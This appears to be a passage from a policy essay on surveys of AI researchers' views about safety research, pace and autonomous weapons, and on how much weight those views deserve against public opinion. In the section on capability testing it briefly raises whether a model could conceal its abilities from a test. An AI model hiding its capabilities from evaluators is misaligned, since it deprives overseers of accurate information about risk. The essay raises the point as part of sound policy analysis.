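| 2022 | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by 19 points while the forecast hardly moved, then barely changed when the forecast moved 13 years earlier. This suggests that expectations about timing were not the main influence on support. But each survey had different respondents, and the question asked how much priority safety research should have relative to its current level. If the field grew between 2016 and 2023, the same answer could reflect a desire for much more safety research in 2023 than in 2016.

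Small shifts in opinion since the surveys would matter most where researchers were evenly divided. If one in twenty of those who wanted faster progress in 2023 now wanted slower progress, the two sides would be level. Most researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons in 2019, and almost a third of those opponents would have to drop their opposition before they were no longer a majority. The old data are therefore a poor guide to which side is ahead on pace today, but a much better guide to whether most researchers still oppose autonomous weapons.

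### A survey that would settle more of this

Zhang and colleagues recommend panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly. They could ask their 2019 respondents the same questions in the same words. They would also need a new sample of authors from the same conferences, because the field has grown and newcomers may think differently. If the original respondents had kept their views but the new sample disagreed with them, opinion in the field would have changed mainly because different people had joined it.

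*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a model for more frequent surveys. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts mainly for forecasts. Adding a few questions on pace, regulation and publication would show whether people who change their forecasts also change what they want. Newer evidence may already exist, since Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 AI Impacts survey were coming soon.

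To measure nonresponse bias, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. Suppose 17% of people responded for the usual payment and 59% of them supported review, while 50% of a random group offered $500 responded and 55% of them supported it. Among the people who responded only because of the larger payment, about 53% would then have supported review ((0.50 × 55 − 0.17 × 59) / 0.33). The people who still didn't respond might have different views, but the team would have measured some of the missing opinions instead of guessing them from h-indexes.

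The survey should also include a random sample from the staff lists of the leading AI companies, with results for research staff reported separately. Conference papers are a poor way to find these researchers, because companies publish less of their most important work. Staff would need to trust that their managers could not see individual answers, so an outside team should run the survey and keep the data. The companies would have to agree to share their lists and let the team publish even embarrassing results.

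## How much weight researchers' views deserve in policy

A legislator who learns that 70% of AI researchers want safety research to get more priority still has to decide how much that should count. Many people would give it more weight than the same percentage from the public. Their argument has three premises:

1. Researchers understand AI better than other people do.
2. This understanding bears on how governments should govern AI.
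3. Researchers' interests do not distort their judgement.

If all three are true, policymakers should give researchers' attitudes special weight. The argument also assumes that researchers broadly agree, because policymakers can't defer to a group that is evenly split.

### Knowledge, relevance and interests

Researchers know more than most people about how to build and test AI systems, but their knowledge has limits that matter for policy. In the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of a typical leading system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices. Researchers who can't explain why a system made a choice have less evidence for predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

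Knowledge also varies widely within the field. Someone who builds software to spot crop diseases counts as an AI researcher in these surveys, but may know little more than a well-read journalist about whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite an idea from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, a researcher's hesitation may be a sign of knowledge, and policymakers should be wary of confident investors and executives. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the idea, but it had no separate group of people one step removed to compare with, so it is a weak test.

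Researchers' knowledge is relevant to some governance decisions but not others. Suppose 1,000 patients have a tumour, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Doctors miss 5% of the tumours in each group, or 50 in total. A new program misses 3% in the majority and 10% in the minority, or 27 + 10 = 37 in total. Researchers can check these figures and say whether more training data would help the minority. But they can't determine from their technical knowledge whether a hospital should accept five more missed tumours in the minority in exchange for 13 fewer overall. The patients have a claim to take part in that decision because it affects them, even if they can't explain how the program works.

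Many people in Britain seem to want a role in decisions about AI. In a survey described in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, 2025), 52% wanted the public to have a say before public services introduce AI, while only one in five would leave the decision to experts.

Company researchers have more confidence in companies than academics do, and everyone in the field has a career that depends on AI. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake, but applied evenly, that rule would exclude almost everybody, including translators who fear for their jobs. It is more useful to check whether people's answers favour their interests. In 2022, Bao asked US AI scientists whether existing regulations for AI applications were sufficient. On average, they disagreed (2.2 on a scale from 1, strongly disagree,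 to 5, strongly agree), which is hard to explain as self-protection.

The field probably attracts people who already like AI, so researchers could value its benefits more than other people do, even if they judge every fact honestly. This makes them unrepresentative when a decision depends on values, but it is no reason to doubt their measurements.

Most AI scientists do not seem to claim that kind of authority. Bao's respondents averaged 2.5 out of 5 on the statement "Scientists know best what is good for the public", which is slight disagreement.

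Governments also have reason to care about researchers' attitudes because they need researchers' help. A testing agency has to hire them, and an incident-reporting scheme relies on them to report. A rule that most of them consider absurd will probably work badly. Hospital rules depend on doctors in the same way, but that doesn't make either profession right about what the rules should achieve.

### Do AI researchers form an epistemic community?

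The GovAI team supported its case for surveying researchers with the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge guides policy. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, argues that governments turn to such networks when they face complex problems and are unsure even where their own interests lie. By his definition, members have recognised expertise and share four things. AI researchers as a whole share only some of them:

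| What members share | Where AI researchers stand |
|---|---|
| Values that give them a reason to act | Most oppose work on autonomous weapons, but they are split on pace |
| Beliefs about what causes the problem and what would solve it | 38% gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 10% chance, while 42% gave them less than 5% |
| Standards for judging evidence | Largely shared for experiments, but there is no agreed way to test claims about systems that don't exist yet |
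| A common policy project | 70% want more priority for safety research, but there is no agreed programme beyond that |

The field is therefore too divided to be one epistemic community. Smaller networks within it might qualify, such as researchers who study how people could lose control of AI or those who study bias. But a government that listens to only one of these networks has already made a political choice about which problems matter most.

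Haas observes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue more than technical merit does. Even when experts agree, policymakers still have to decide who gets what and what to give up for it. Some of the research he draws on suggests that leaders defer only to advice that serves their existing aims. Politicians can easily find eminent researchers who agree with them, whether they want fast AI development or a halt.

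Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for AI's most extreme risks. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating nuclear arms control. Because no nuclear war had taken place, leaders' expectations of one depended on the experts' theories and models. Beliefs about extinction from AI rest on theory in much the same way.

This history shows that experts can shape policy on an event nobody has seen, but not that their theories were correct. The idea of epistemic communities mainly explains how experts gain influence, not whether they deserve it. It is also a weak basis for predicting what AI researchers will achieve. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most research has studied groups of scientists, one case at a time, so it gives little idea of how often such groups fail.

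### What researchers think of the public

Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely", 44% "to a large extent", and 17% "not much" or "hardly at all".

Grace and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a belief that the public misunderstands AI. That is reasonable, but "people" could also include journalists, politicians or rival researchers. It is also unclear which concerns the question covers. In the same survey, 86% of those who rated a list of scenarios thought false information made with AI, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers evidently don't consider that worry a misunderstanding, so many of the 55% may have been thinking of killer robots from films.

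The UCL survey supports this. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about their greatest worry, public misunderstanding of AI was the fifth most common answer, with 5.4% of the 3,718 answers. Only about four answers (0.1%) concerned a lack of public involvement in governing AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation concludes that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, believing that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it. This belief fits researchers' preference for involving the public only after development.

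Bao's results seem to show more support for public involvement. When asked who should have a say in developing new AI regulations, 91% of respondents included university scientists, 76% included citizens and 47% included large technology companies. The findings don't really conflict, because someone can want citizens to help write the rules for AI products but not to choose research topics. The question also allowed only yes or no for each group, so, as Bao points out, a scientist who ticked both "university scientists" and "citizens" might still want the scientists to make the final decision.

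Respondents differed in how many groups they would include. Bao sorted them into five classes, the largest of which (30%) wanted all 13 listed groups to have a say. Another 17% were reluctant to include almost any group, though 73% of that class would include university scientists. Respondents who read more about AI's social effects were more likely to be in the inclusive class, but they may have read more because they already cared about other groups' views.

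### Is the public just badly informed?

Politicians sometimes use the deficit model too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that too often "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation".

Sociologists object that people may understand a technology well and still distrust it because they dislike who controls it or who suffers when it fails. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that people have nuanced views that don't depend on technical detail. Black and Asian people in the institute's survey, for example, were much more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing. Learning how the software compares faces would not address someone's concern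 that the police will use it mostly on people like them.

The best reply is that some public beliefs about AI are wrong, which affects what people ask for, and that people can't object to uses of AI they don't know about. The same article describes focus groups on military AI whose participants drew their assumptions largely from inaccurate stories and conspiracy theories on social media. It also reports that 61% of people in the institute's survey had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

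Knowledge matters, but that doesn't justify the deficit model, which attributes public worry about AI to a lack of understanding. Someone who learns that software may assess their benefit claim could easily become more worried. Researchers also have gaps in their knowledge. The UCL Centre found that they want AI to reflect human values but don't pay attention to social science research, which contains much of the evidence about those values.

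Workshops can give people information and ask for their judgement at the same time. Think Digital Partners describes workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that writes transcripts and meeting summaries for social workers. After discussing it, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks, which shows that members of the public can examine a particular tool and approve of it. The article contrasts the 74% with the 13% who had been satisfied with existing social care, but the two figures answer different questions, so they don't show that discussion changed anyone's mind.

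Public participation exercises often have little effect on decisions. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI laboratories, found that the laboratories involved the public piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide anything. It also found that companies had no incentive to be open about this involvement. In *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI*, Baobao Zhang, who led the GovAI survey, recommends that US public agencies fund citizens' assemblies on AI so that the assemblies are independent of companies.

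### A rule on testing for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a legislature wants companies to test whether new models can help someone make a deadly virus. It has to decide which test to require, what score should block a release, and who should pay.

Expert evidence should be close to decisive in the choice of test. Lawmakers can't tell by intuition whether a test measures real laboratory skill or whether a model could conceal its abilities. The relevant experts are the people who design such tests and the biologists who know which steps are difficult. Ten of these experts who have run the test are a better guide than a survey of 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom have never worked on the problem.

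The choice of passing score depends partly on how much risk society will accept. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous. A strict cut-off would catch all five but also block 20 harmless models, while a lenient one would catch four and block five harmless models. Choosing the strict cut-off means blocking 15 more harmless models to catch one more dangerous one. Specialists can estimate these numbers and how bad the harm might be. Researchers should advise on whether the trade is worthwhile, but elected officials should decide. Researchers at the companies have a stake in who pays, so on that question they should be treated like any other interested party.

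The public can contribute more to some tests than to others. *Experimental Publics* studies public red-teaming events, where people try to make AI systems misbehave. It distinguishes instrumental feedback, which helps developers find faults, from deliberative feedback, which gives people a voice in how AI should be governed. A parent might notice a chatbot encouraging a teenager to skip meals, a problem an engineer might not think to look for. Parents would be little help in testing a model's knowledge of virology, but they have as much right as virologists to a view on how much danger is acceptable.

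### A decision to slow development

A legislature might consider a law that would slow the most advanced AI development for a year. Some of what it would need to know is technical, such as how quickly models are improving, what safety researchers could achieve in a year, and whether inspectors could detect cheating. Researchers' evidence should count heavily on all of these, though inspection also depends on diplomacy and law.

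Researchers' overall preference should count for much less. In 2023 they were almost evenly split on whether progress should be faster or slower, so neither side can claim to speak for the field. The split does give legislators a reason to distrust anyone who says that science requires a slowdown or rules one out. Legislators would learn more by asking researchers on each side what they expect to happen and what evidence would change their minds.

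Even if researchers agreed completely on the facts, legislators would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If engineers agree that a dam has a 1% chance of failing, the people living below it should still have a say in whether to keep it. Advanced AI could expose everyone to a risk like this, and most people would have no way to avoid it.

Polls suggest that many members of the public want caution. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of US adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for the first position, and the wording "proven safe" makes it hard to reject. In a British survey that mentioned a drawback of regulation, two thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if it slowed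 development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

Neither result should bind a legislature. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* warns that the results of such surveys depend heavily on their design. Neither of these two included a question about how long a delay people would accept. National polls also leave out people in other countries, who would share the risks, and give no extra weight to patients waiting for a treatment that AI might discover.

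A slowdown would also affect people's jobs. In the same British survey, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Researchers can help predict which jobs AI will be able to do next year. But a call-centre worker has at least as strong a claim as a researcher to be heard on whether to slow AI development to protect the people who hold those jobs, or to tax companies and pay for retraining instead.

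Citing researchers may not make the decision more acceptable, either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans' trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party. A government that defended a slowdown only by saying that scientists wanted it would have trouble persuading voters who lack that trust.

When researchers disagree this much, a legislature can look for measures that make sense whichever side is right. Paying for better ways to detect secret training runs would be sensible if the risk of catastrophe were 10%, and probably still worthwhile if it were 1%. A one-year halt is much harder to justify at 1%, so legislators who vote for one should explain why they accept the higher estimate, or why even a 1% risk is too much.
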